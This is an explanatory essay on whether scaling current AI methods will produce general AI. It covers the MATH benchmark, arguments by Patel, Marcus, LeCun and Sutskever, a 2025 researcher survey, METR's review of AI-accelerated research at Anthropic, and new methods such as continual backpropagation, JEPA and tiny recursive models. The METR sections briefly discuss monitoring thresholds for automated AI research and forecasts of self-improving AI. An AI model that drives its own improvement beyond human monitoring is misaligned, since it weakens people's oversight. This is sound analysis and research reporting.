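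In March 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a test of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model they tried solved about 7%. By extending the trend, they estimated that a model would need about $10^{35}$ weights to solve 40%, and they concluded that progress would probably take new algorithms, not just more scale. Fifteen months later, Google's Minerva solved 50% with 540 billion weights.

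Minerva's size only partly explains its score. Google had given an existing model more training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, had it write out its working, and took the most common of many answers to each question. Without the vote, it solved about 34% of the questions. So Hendrycks and colleagues were right that methods had to change, but the changes were small and took little more than a year. They also depended on scale, because writing out the working helps large models far more than small ones.

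Recent gains also come from both scale and new methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability. It attributes this to reasoning models, which combine a newer training method with more computing power.

### The bet on checkable tasks

Dwarkesh Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) sets out the case for scale before disputing it. The laboratories, he writes, are betting on millions of tasks that a program can check, in thousands of RL environments. An environment is a practice setting with its own scoring, such as a copy of a program that lacks one feature, with tests that pass once the feature works. The laboratories expect a model that has practised in enough environments to pick up general skills, such as keeping an open-ended project moving for weeks despite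 errors and ambiguity. Optimists add that language processing researchers once had a long list of "fundamental" problems, most of which disappeared when companies trained large enough models.

The optimists argue that sample efficiency in training hardly matters. They grant that a model in training is about a millionth as efficient as a person, but the company pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Suppose a person needs 100 hours to learn some skill, so a model needs 100 million. If people then use the skill a billion times, that is six minutes of practice per use, which is cheap. If they use it only 10,000 times, it is 10,000 hours per use, and teaching a person would be far cheaper.

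The argument that training costs can be spread over many customers is therefore strong for skills that many of them want, such as programming, but weak for knowledge that only one employer needs, such as why its billing system fails at the end of each quarter. No company will pay for millions of hours of practice on that problem, so the model has to learn it from a few examples after training.

### Six months of work in a context window

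Employees often become useful only after about six months on the job. Optimists about scaling propose putting those six months of experience into the model's context window.

The length of the context window alone may not be a serious obstacle. Someone who read full-time for six months, or about 1,040 hours, at 250 words a minute would get through about 16 million words, or 21 million tokens. Several commercial models accept about one million tokens, so the window would have to grow about twentyfold. It has already grown about 500-fold since GPT-3, which accepted 2,048 tokens. But video takes up far more tokens than text, and in the standard design the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. A session 20 times as long would need about 400 times as many comparisons, unless developers find designs that need fewer, as they have been trying to do.

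Models also tend to get worse as the context window fills up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that this may happen when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't carry over reliably to long ones, and asks how office-style practice tasks could then prepare a model to build a business from scratch. He admits he may be reading too much into it. Developers could train on longer contexts, but each long attempt is expensive and yields little feedback.

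Even a model that learned very well within a session would lose what it had learned when the session ended. Patel estimates that laboratories use 30–50% of their computing power to run models for users, and that almost none of this work makes the models better. He compares the current model to a brilliant graduate student who has only studied case studies and has never been allowed to take an internship. The most useful information, such as which mistakes the model makes in real organisations, appears only after release.

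### Tasks that can be scored but not repeated

Patel's main objection to the bet starts from the observation that models have improved much more slowly at using a computer through its screen than at programming or mathematics, even though the results are easy to check. For example, an online purchase either goes through or it doesn't. He thinks this is because practice must also be what he calls grindable, meaning that a thousand copies of the model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. A developer can copy a software project a thousand times but can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them.

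Companies can build imitation versions of Gmail or Slack, but Patel says this still takes a lot of human labour. He expects progress on computer use to speed up once models can write accurate imitations themselves. He also mentions other reasons for the slow progress, including a shortage of good image and video data in pre-training. The example therefore shows that repeatable practice helps, but not how much of the delay comes from the lack of it.

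Patel's argument is stronger for work that nobody can simulate in a data centre. He asks what environment could make a model as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson, or as good at building a rocket company as Elon Musk. The United States has held 60 presidential elections, and nobody can rerun one with a different slogan. A campaign takes months, conditions change from one to the next, and a single result doesn't show which decisions mattered. Johnson had run for the Senate only once, and lost, before he won his seat in 1948. Patel concludes that sample efficiency is unavoidable in such fields, because a model has to learn a lot from a few experiences.

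Johnson and Musk set a very high standard, however. Most politicians never match Johnson, and an AI system could be as good as an ordinary campaign manager without matching him. It also wouldn't start from nothing, because models are trained on the histories, memoirs and court records from which people learn much of what they know about politics and law. But those records describe what other people tried, and a model can't use them to find out what would have happened to its own plan.

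As Patel says, it is an open question whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks, and experiments could answer it. The best evidence that they do is GPT-6 Astra's performance on unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games. However, those games are small, quick and easy to repeat, so they resemble the tasks on which models already do well.

### Marcus, LeCun and Hassabis

Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that scaling laws are observations about past models and, like Moore's law for computer chips, might stop holding. GPT-4 came out a year later and did far better than its predecessor on many tests, so the title was a poor forecast. His complaint about reliability has held up better, since models still confidently state falsehoods and agents still give inconsistent results on the same task.

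Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, objects to the kind of model as well as its size. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said before leaving Meta, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. He thinks a system needs to learn how its actions change the world, and that predicting the next word is a poor way to learn this. Transformer gives the example of driving, which models can't do despite having trained on many books about it.

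LeCun has also been wrong about particular limits. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. Later models answered such questions correctly. They may have read the answer, since the example was well known by then, but they also handle many everyday physical situations that aren't well-known examples. The driving example is a weaker argument against general AI than it seems, because general AI concerns intellectual work and developers haven't trained chatbots to drive.

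Both men's specific forecasts have held up worse than their general criticisms. That is a reason to be less confident in claims that scale will never produce a particular ability. It is weaker evidence about whether models' abilities will become dependable, or whether models will learn from few examples outside the tests.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that there was about an even chance that existing methods would be enough for general AI without another breakthrough. According to Transformer, there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and language models might reach general AI before any of the alternatives is ready.

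### What 475 researchers thought in 2025

Critics most often quote a figure from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) published a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 researchers, together with a survey of 475 people. When asked how likely it was that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

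The survey question covered all current approaches, but The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models. Someone who doubted that language models would be enough but expected a mixture of current approaches to succeed would not be among the 76%. The survey therefore found broader scepticism than the headline suggests.

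About 67% of the respondents worked in academia, 19% worked in companies, and 53% were in North America, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. A random sample of 475 people would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but these respondents chose to answer the survey, so the real uncertainty is larger. Academics rarely get to train the largest models and may underrate them, while company researchers have a financial stake in scale. The respondents also weren't especially keen on AGI, since 77% prioritized AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

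The panel's list of shortcomings includes weak long-term planning, no continual learning, and no human-like memory for particular events, and it overlaps with the gaps that Sutskever described eight months later. But the report appeared in March 2025, a year and a half before Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result, and opinions may have changed since. Reinforcement learning on language models was also new then. A respondent who expected scaled-up pre-training to fall short could fairly claim to have been right, since laboratories did change their methods. The survey doesn't distinguish that doubt from the belief that today's methods will also fall short.

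### Anthropic's models improve twice as fast

Neither camp gave much weight to the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews with its staff. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

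The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure was 1.7 in the public technical document for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

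The interval covers only the error in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of the tests' tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The comparison also depends on the earlier period, which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the company's normal pace was a quarter faster than its pace in those months, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

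METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It subjectively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't have sustained it for this long. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

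Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's report, which was originally about 100 pages long. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that describing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could give other companies a road map, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

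Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to report that AI was greatly speeding up its progress. But it had also promised stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development once AI was producing two years of progress in one, which gave it a reason to report a smaller speedup. Its public report in August put the speedup at less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

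### Could faster research find the missing ideas?

METR's finding counts against the view that progress depends only on scale, because Anthropic's fastest recorded progress didn't come from faster growth in computing power. It presumably came from better methods, but Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell whether these were many small improvements to the current approach or something closer to a new idea.

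But the finding is a bigger problem for the argument that general AI is far off because it needs new ideas. That argument assumes people search for ideas at a steady pace. If scaled-up models speed up the search, general AI could need new ideas and still arrive soon. An idea that would have taken ten years to find would take five at twice the pace, and between three and eight across METR's range. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI that improves itself without people less than a year away.

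AI doesn't need good judgement to help in this way. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Suppose one idea in 200 is a real advance. A team that tests 50 ideas a year will wait four years for an advance on average, and a team that tests 500 will wait about five months. Sutskever's claim that computers are already large enough to try most ideas makes this mechanism more plausible.

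The speedup may not extend to finding the missing ideas, though. The index measures tasks that a program can check, and METR says it is even less certain how the acceleration affects broader, vaguer work. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. When METR asked models to design evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and designing an evaluation is probably easier than finding a new way for machines to learn. Testing an idea about generalisation may also require a large training run, if the benefit doesn't show in smaller ones.

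Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of its hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*). These figures are unaudited, and even a vague coding task produces a program that people can test by running it. Still, the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that models improve only on fully specified tasks.

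Staff at Anthropic said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, but it is still useful for seeing how judgement could limit the whole process. Engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for such cases. If AI speeds up a share $f$ of the work by a factor $s$ and leaves the rest alone, the overall speedup is

$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$

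If $s$ is 12 and the overall speedup is 2, then $f$ is about 55%. Making AI infinitely fast at that 55% would raise the overall speedup only to 2.2, because people would still do the other 45% at the old pace. If the staff exaggerated and $s$ is really 3, then $f$ is 75% and the maximum speedup is 4. In either case, large further gains require AI to take over the remaining work, such as choosing which experiments are worth a large training run, or to shorten the wait for results. The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mixture of tasks. They actually do more of the tasks that become faster, so the formula somewhat underestimates the maximum speedup.

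METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### General AI with the gaps still open

The argument for new ideas also assumes that general AI requires closing the gaps. Whether it does depends on how general AI is defined. A system that beat people at 60% of paid work and was useless for the other 40% would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires only "most" such work. It would not meet the broader definition, which covers the full range of intellectual work.

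Research can tolerate a lot of unreliability, because a laboratory can try many times and keep the best result, as long as somebody can identify it. Anthropic tests each new model on making training code run faster, and measures the result by timing the code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Choosing a research direction is different, because finding the best of 20 directions this way would mean funding all 20 and waiting for the results.

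Poor sample efficiency does less harm where many employers need the same skill. The rules of accounting are much the same from one company to the next, so a developer can pay for a huge amount of practice and spread the cost across many customers. An accountant also has to know things about a particular company, such as why it changed how it records sales three years ago, but a model can read that in a file if somebody wrote it down. Poor sample efficiency still matters for knowledge that nobody wrote down and for jobs that are new or rare. A system with this weakness could still do most paid work, but it could not learn every job a person can, which the broader definition of general AI requires.

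General AI might therefore require closing the gaps, but a system that still has them could help to close them. To do AI research, it would have to write code, run experiments and read the results, but not win elections or run a shop. Much of this work meets Patel's condition, since a program can score it and a thousand copies of the system can attempt it. The exceptions are the largest training runs, which even a rich laboratory can't repeat a thousand times, and deciding what to try in them.

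## What new ideas are proposed, and what have they shown?

Sutskever won't say which idea he is pursuing, but other researchers have published theirs. Some want models to judge their own progress during a task, or to keep learning after release. Others design systems as world models from the start, run a very small network over the same problem many times, or train networks to combine what they know in new ways. Each proposal addresses a different part of the gap between models and people. The networks tested range from about 1.4 million weights to a billion or more.

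### Judging progress before the final score

A value function lets a learner judge an attempt before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever gave Patel a similar example for language models. Suppose a model spends a thousand steps on one approach to a maths problem and then concludes that it is hopeless. With a value function, the training algorithm could immediately make the model less likely to choose that approach in similar situations.

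The standard way to learn such estimates is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s. In its simplest form, for a task with one mark at the end, the rule is

$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha \, [V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)]$

where $V(s_t)$ is the estimated chance of success at step $t$ and $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Suppose the estimate falls from 60% to 20% after one action, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The rule lowers the earlier estimate to 56%, and the 40-point drop is a sign that the action was a bad one. At the last step the actual result replaces $V(s_{t+1})$. Over many attempts, the effect of the result spreads back to the decisions that caused it.

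A value function that learns only from final scores can't contain more information than those scores did. It stores information from earlier attempts and applies it sooner, which fits Sutskever's view that value functions only speed up learning. For tasks that last months, though, that speedup could determine whether anyone can afford the training.

Programs that play chess and Go already rely on value functions, but there is less evidence that these help language models. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had people mark about 800,000 individual steps in solutions to maths problems, and trained a model to score steps. When this model chose the best of many attempts at each problem, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model that had learned only from final answers. The method needed a great deal of human marking, and the researchers used the scores to choose between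 finished answers, not to train the model that wrote them.

Patel pointed out that China's DeepSeek had found value estimates hard to learn, because there are so many possible attempts and programmers often have a wrong idea and then recover from it. Sutskever called this a lack of faith in deep learning, but he offered no results. Developers can also ask a second language model to judge unfinished work, though the accuracy of the estimate then depends on how well that model judges. METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

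Sutskever thinks people have a much better value function than AI models do, and that emotions partly supply it. He recalled a patient who lost all emotion after brain damage but could still speak well and solve small puzzles. The man took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions are useful in so many situations because they are simple, though hunger is a poor guide where food is plentiful. This single recalled case supports the idea that people need such a signal, but it doesn't show how to give a network one.

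### Why networks stop learning

Continual learning means learning from experience after deployment without losing earlier skills. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on a new task can ruin its older skills. This happens because a network keeps all its skills in the same weights, and the training changes those weights to reduce errors on the new task alone. Developers usually avoid this by training a new network from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a language model.

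The other obstacle is that a network can lose the ability to learn new things. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained an image-recognition network on a long series of tasks. In each one, it learned to tell two new kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks were all about equally hard. The network got up to 88% of test images right on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

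The researchers, who include Sutton, found a similar collapse in a simulated ant learning to walk. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then fell, even though its surroundings had not changed. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt. Many of the networks' units (artificial neurons) had become inactive or duplicated one another, which left little variety for new learning.

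Their remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network in the usual way but occasionally resets a unit that contributes little. The algorithm keeps a running score for each unit $i$:

$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's output and the $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights, so a unit with a small output or small outgoing weights gets a low score. The algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the reset doesn't disturb what the network already does. It then doesn't reset that unit again for a while. Resets are rare; in one experiment, a layer of 512 units had about one every 200 updates.

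Continual backpropagation kept the image network learning through thousands of tasks, and with a small penalty on large weights it also kept the simulated ant improving. Two simpler methods also did well on the image tasks. One was the penalty alone, a standard technique, and the other combined it with small random changes to every weight. Continual backpropagation did best, but existing tools can solve much of the problem.

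The experiments leave open how much the problem matters in very large networks. In a test with handwritten digits, larger networks lost less of their ability to learn, although even the largest lost some. Dohare and colleagues didn't test language models, because a systematic study would have required too many expensive training runs. The problem may therefore be mild in practice at larger scales. The experiments also leave open whether continual backpropagation reduces forgetting. When the researchers added new classes of image over time, they kept training the network on all the old classes to keep forgetting out of the results.

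### Companies and methods for learning on the job

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. That claim goes well beyond what the 2024 experiments showed. The company aims to build a mind with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

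Sutton and Javed base their plan on what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Whatever an agent learns in advance is therefore an approximation that it has to keep updating. They consider training on synthetic data a big mistake, which puts them at odds with laboratories that train models in thousands of simulated environments. But Waymo trained partly on simulated miles and its cars drive well, so the hypothesis supports adding learning after release more than it supports giving up simulation.

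Sutskever has similar plans for SSI. He told Patel that a human being is not a general AI in the usual sense, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He imagines releasing something like a very bright fifteen-year-old who could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel added that copies of such a model could learn different jobs at the same time and pool what they learned, which people can't do. Pooling would probably require solving forgetting first, since one set of weights would have to hold the lessons from thousands of jobs.

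Some methods already change a model's weights during use, such as the test-time training behind the best score in the 2024 ARC contest. These changes usually last for only one question, so they help the model learn from a few examples but not remember what it learned.

*Nested Learning* (2025), from researchers at Google, treats a model as several learning processes, one inside another, that run at different speeds. Fast parts adapt to the current text, while slow parts change little and preserve older knowledge. The researchers built a model called Hope this way and compared it with transformers, the standard design for language models, and with newer recurrent networks. The tests included language modelling, finding facts hidden in long texts, and answering questions about patient records and research papers. Doing well on such tests is useful, but a long document is much easier to learn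 from than six months in a job, where nobody marks the important facts and some of them later turn out to be wrong.

### Predicting what matters and ignoring the rest

Yann LeCun's alternative to language models is JEPA, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. A model that predicts every pixel of a video has to guess how each leaf on a tree will flutter, which is impossible and rarely matters. JEPA predicts a compressed description instead. In a simplified form, training reduces the error

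$\lVert P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert$

where $x$ is the visible part of a video, $y$ is a hidden part, $E$ is a network that turns video into a compressed description, and $P$ predicts the description of the hidden part from that of the visible part. If $E$ gave every video the same description, the error would be zero and the system would have learned nothing. To make this less likely, $\bar{E}$ is a copy of $E$ that changes only slowly and isn't trained directly on the error.

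Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the largest published demonstration. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey, Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, and it then correctly identified actions in a standard set of short clips 77.3% of the time. Meta's researchers next used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a version that also takes a robot's actions into account. Given a picture of the goal, this version predicts a description of where different sequences of movements would lead, and chooses the sequence whose description is closest to the goal's.

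*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports how this worked on two robot arms in different laboratories, with no training on the particular tasks. The robots always succeeded at reaching a position. They did less well with objects:

| Task | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 65% | 25% |
| Move while holding it | 75% | 75% |
| Pick it up and put it down elsewhere | 80% | 65% |

The success rate was much higher for picking up a box and moving it than for only grasping it, although the longer task should be harder. This is probably because people supplied three pictures for the longer task, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place, which left the system less to plan. The samples also seem to be small. Each laboratory's figures are multiples of 10%, which suggests ten attempts per task. With 20 attempts in all, the true rate for grasping a box could be from about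 11% to 47%.

V-JEPA 2's adaptation to robots with 62 hours of data is less impressive given that it had first trained on a million hours of video, roughly 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has spent awake. Language models also adapt with little data only after extensive general training.

LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is trying to extend the approach to many more situations. Transformer explains that such a system could in theory also plan abstract work, for example by breaking "launch in a new market" into steps and simulating their effects. For now, simulating before acting works for fairly short, specific tasks. Predicting in an abstract space also doesn't guarantee the deeper kind of world model that researchers looked for in the orbit experiments. A JEPA trained on the motion of planets could learn a compressed description of their paths without representing force.

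### A seven-million-weight network that beat much larger ones

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) attracted attention in October 2025 because it did better on ARC-AGI than several well-known language models with a tiny fraction of their size. Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, built it with only two layers and about 7 million weights (*Less is More*, 2025). A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and one wrong token can spoil it. TRM instead drafts the whole answer and then revises it repeatedly.

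The network holds the question $x$, a draft answer $y$ and working notes $z$, all as lists of numbers. It updates $z$ six times from the question, the draft and the old notes, then updates $y$ from the notes. It does this three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. Each update uses the same two layers, so an answer can pass through $2 \times 7 \times 3 \times 16 = 672$ layers using the weights of only two. During training, the network gets a correction after every round, which teaches it to improve whatever draft it has.

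TRM trained on 1,000 Sudokus, each reshuffled 1,000 times, and solved 87.4% of about 423,000 extremely hard new ones. The language models in the comparison solved none. TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (37.0% and 4.9%) but behind Grok 4 (66.7% and 16.0%). Using four layers instead of two, with about the same amount of computation, lowered its Sudoku score to 79.5%, probably because a bigger network memorises a small training set more easily.

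Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined a released version of the Tiny Recursive Model and found that repeated revision raised its score only from 38.25% after the first step of recursion to 40.5% at the end. Voting contributed far more. The system answers 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grid rotated, and takes the most common answer. Without voting, the score fell from 40% to 29.25%.

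They also found that TRM scored zero when given the wrong identification code for a puzzle. TRM learns each puzzle's rule beforehand, by training on the example pairs. When it answers, its input is only the test grid and the code, which it uses to retrieve the rule. The zero is therefore weaker evidence against TRM than it sounds, because a person who saw the test grid without the examples would also fail.

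The zero does, however, show that TRM learns slowly, even though it needs little data. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) notes that networks of this type train from scratch on the contest's own puzzles instead of first training on similar ones. The rules allow this, since every solver may use the examples, but a new puzzle then requires more training. A person studies two or three examples for a few minutes, while TRM's original training took about three days on four powerful processors.

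TRM's predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), had two networks that worked at different speeds, a design inspired by the brain. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau's summary of ARC Prize's analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, correcting the draft answer over several rounds raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the two-speed design added only about three points to a simpler network's score.

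*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) simplified the design further by merging the draft and the notes into one list of numbers, some of which change quickly and others slowly, and reading the answer only from the slow ones. This version reached 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. On Sudoku, extra rounds of revision did help, raising accuracy from 91.2% with 16 rounds to 96.7% with 64. Repeated revision therefore seems to matter more when a problem has many interlocking constraints than when the hard part is finding the rule.

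Other small systems search for a program that solves the puzzle. According to ARC Prize, SOAR retrains a language model on its own attempts to write such programs and reached up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1. CompressARC trains a network on one puzzle at a time, looking for the shortest description that accounts for the examples. It solved roughly 20–34% of the puzzles with no earlier training. In Chollet's terms, few systems have achieved as much skill from so little experience.

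### Learning to combine words

Someone who learns what "skip" means can immediately understand "skip backwards". Neural networks have often failed at this, and critics have treated the failure as a basic flaw since the 1980s. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to fix it through training alone. Lake had also co-written the 2016 paper that made an early case for new ideas.

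Researchers trained an ordinary transformer with 1.4 million weights on 100,000 small invented languages. Each language had its own rules, which the network had to infer from a few examples and apply to new phrases. They then gave the network and 25 people the same test. For example, if "dax" means a red circle and "dax fep" means three red circles, someone who knows that "wif" means a green circle should be able to work out that "wif fep" means three green circles. People gave the exact right answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. When the answer was longer than any in the examples they had studied, people got 72.5% right and the network 77.8%.

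The match is close partly because the researchers trained the network to make human-like mistakes at about the human rate. When they took its most likely answer each time, the best of ten training runs got everything right. People needed 23 minutes on average, whereas the network practised 50 times on each of its 100,000 languages.

Two existing tests showed the method's limit. In one, the network sees "jump" by itself once and must then carry out instructions such as "jump around right twice". A transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% of these wrong, and the new method cut that to 0.22%. But when the tests required longer answers or new kinds of sentence, the method failed every time. Lake and Baroni conclude that it works when a new problem resembles the ones in training, even if the particular words are new. How a network could generalise to new kinds of problem remains unsolved.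 The large laboratories' bet on practice environments raises the same question on a much larger scale.

### Breakthroughs or extensions?

Most of these proposals develop ideas that are decades old. The table gives an early form of each and the approximate size of the network used in the work described above.

| Proposal | Early form | Size tested |
|---|---|---|
| Continual backpropagation | Pandemonium, a 1959 program that replaced its less useful parts | 11 million weights |
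| V-JEPA 2 | Siamese networks, which compare inputs in an abstract space (1993) | 1 billion |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Universal Transformer, which reuses one layer repeatedly (2018) | 7 million |
| Compositional meta-learning | Work on "learning to learn" in the late 1980s | 1.4 million |

Old ideas can still lead to breakthroughs, since neural networks were decades old when AlexNet made them famous. It matters more whether an idea keeps its advantage when others scale up the standard method, and TRM did not keep its advantage on ARC-AGI-2. In October 2025 it was ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by July 2026 commercial models had passed 90%, and in November the simplified version still scored 8.3%. The comparison is lopsided, because the network costs almost nothing to run and Glass and colleagues deliberately kept to TRM's modest size. Still, it shows that a clever small-scale design can lose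 its lead within a year.

Large companies have taken up parts of these ideas. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that many developers have used to train language models on human feedback, includes a value function, although Sutskever says value functions play no prominent role in current practice. Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would build large generative models to simulate the world, and such simulators already help train self-driving cars. However, these simulators generate images, which LeCun wants to avoid. Researchers have also begun to measure how looped language models improve with scale. The leading companies publish little about their training, so outsiders can't be sure what else they have adopted, but the models they release still generally have frozen weights.

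Sutskever cites past breakthroughs to support his claim that computers are already large enough to test most ideas. AlexNet was trained on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64, which he estimates equal about two of today's. At the time of the interview, SSI had raised $3 billion, while by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever's response to this gap was that his rivals split their computing power among many products and projects. But he agreed with Patel that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it with increasing computing power.
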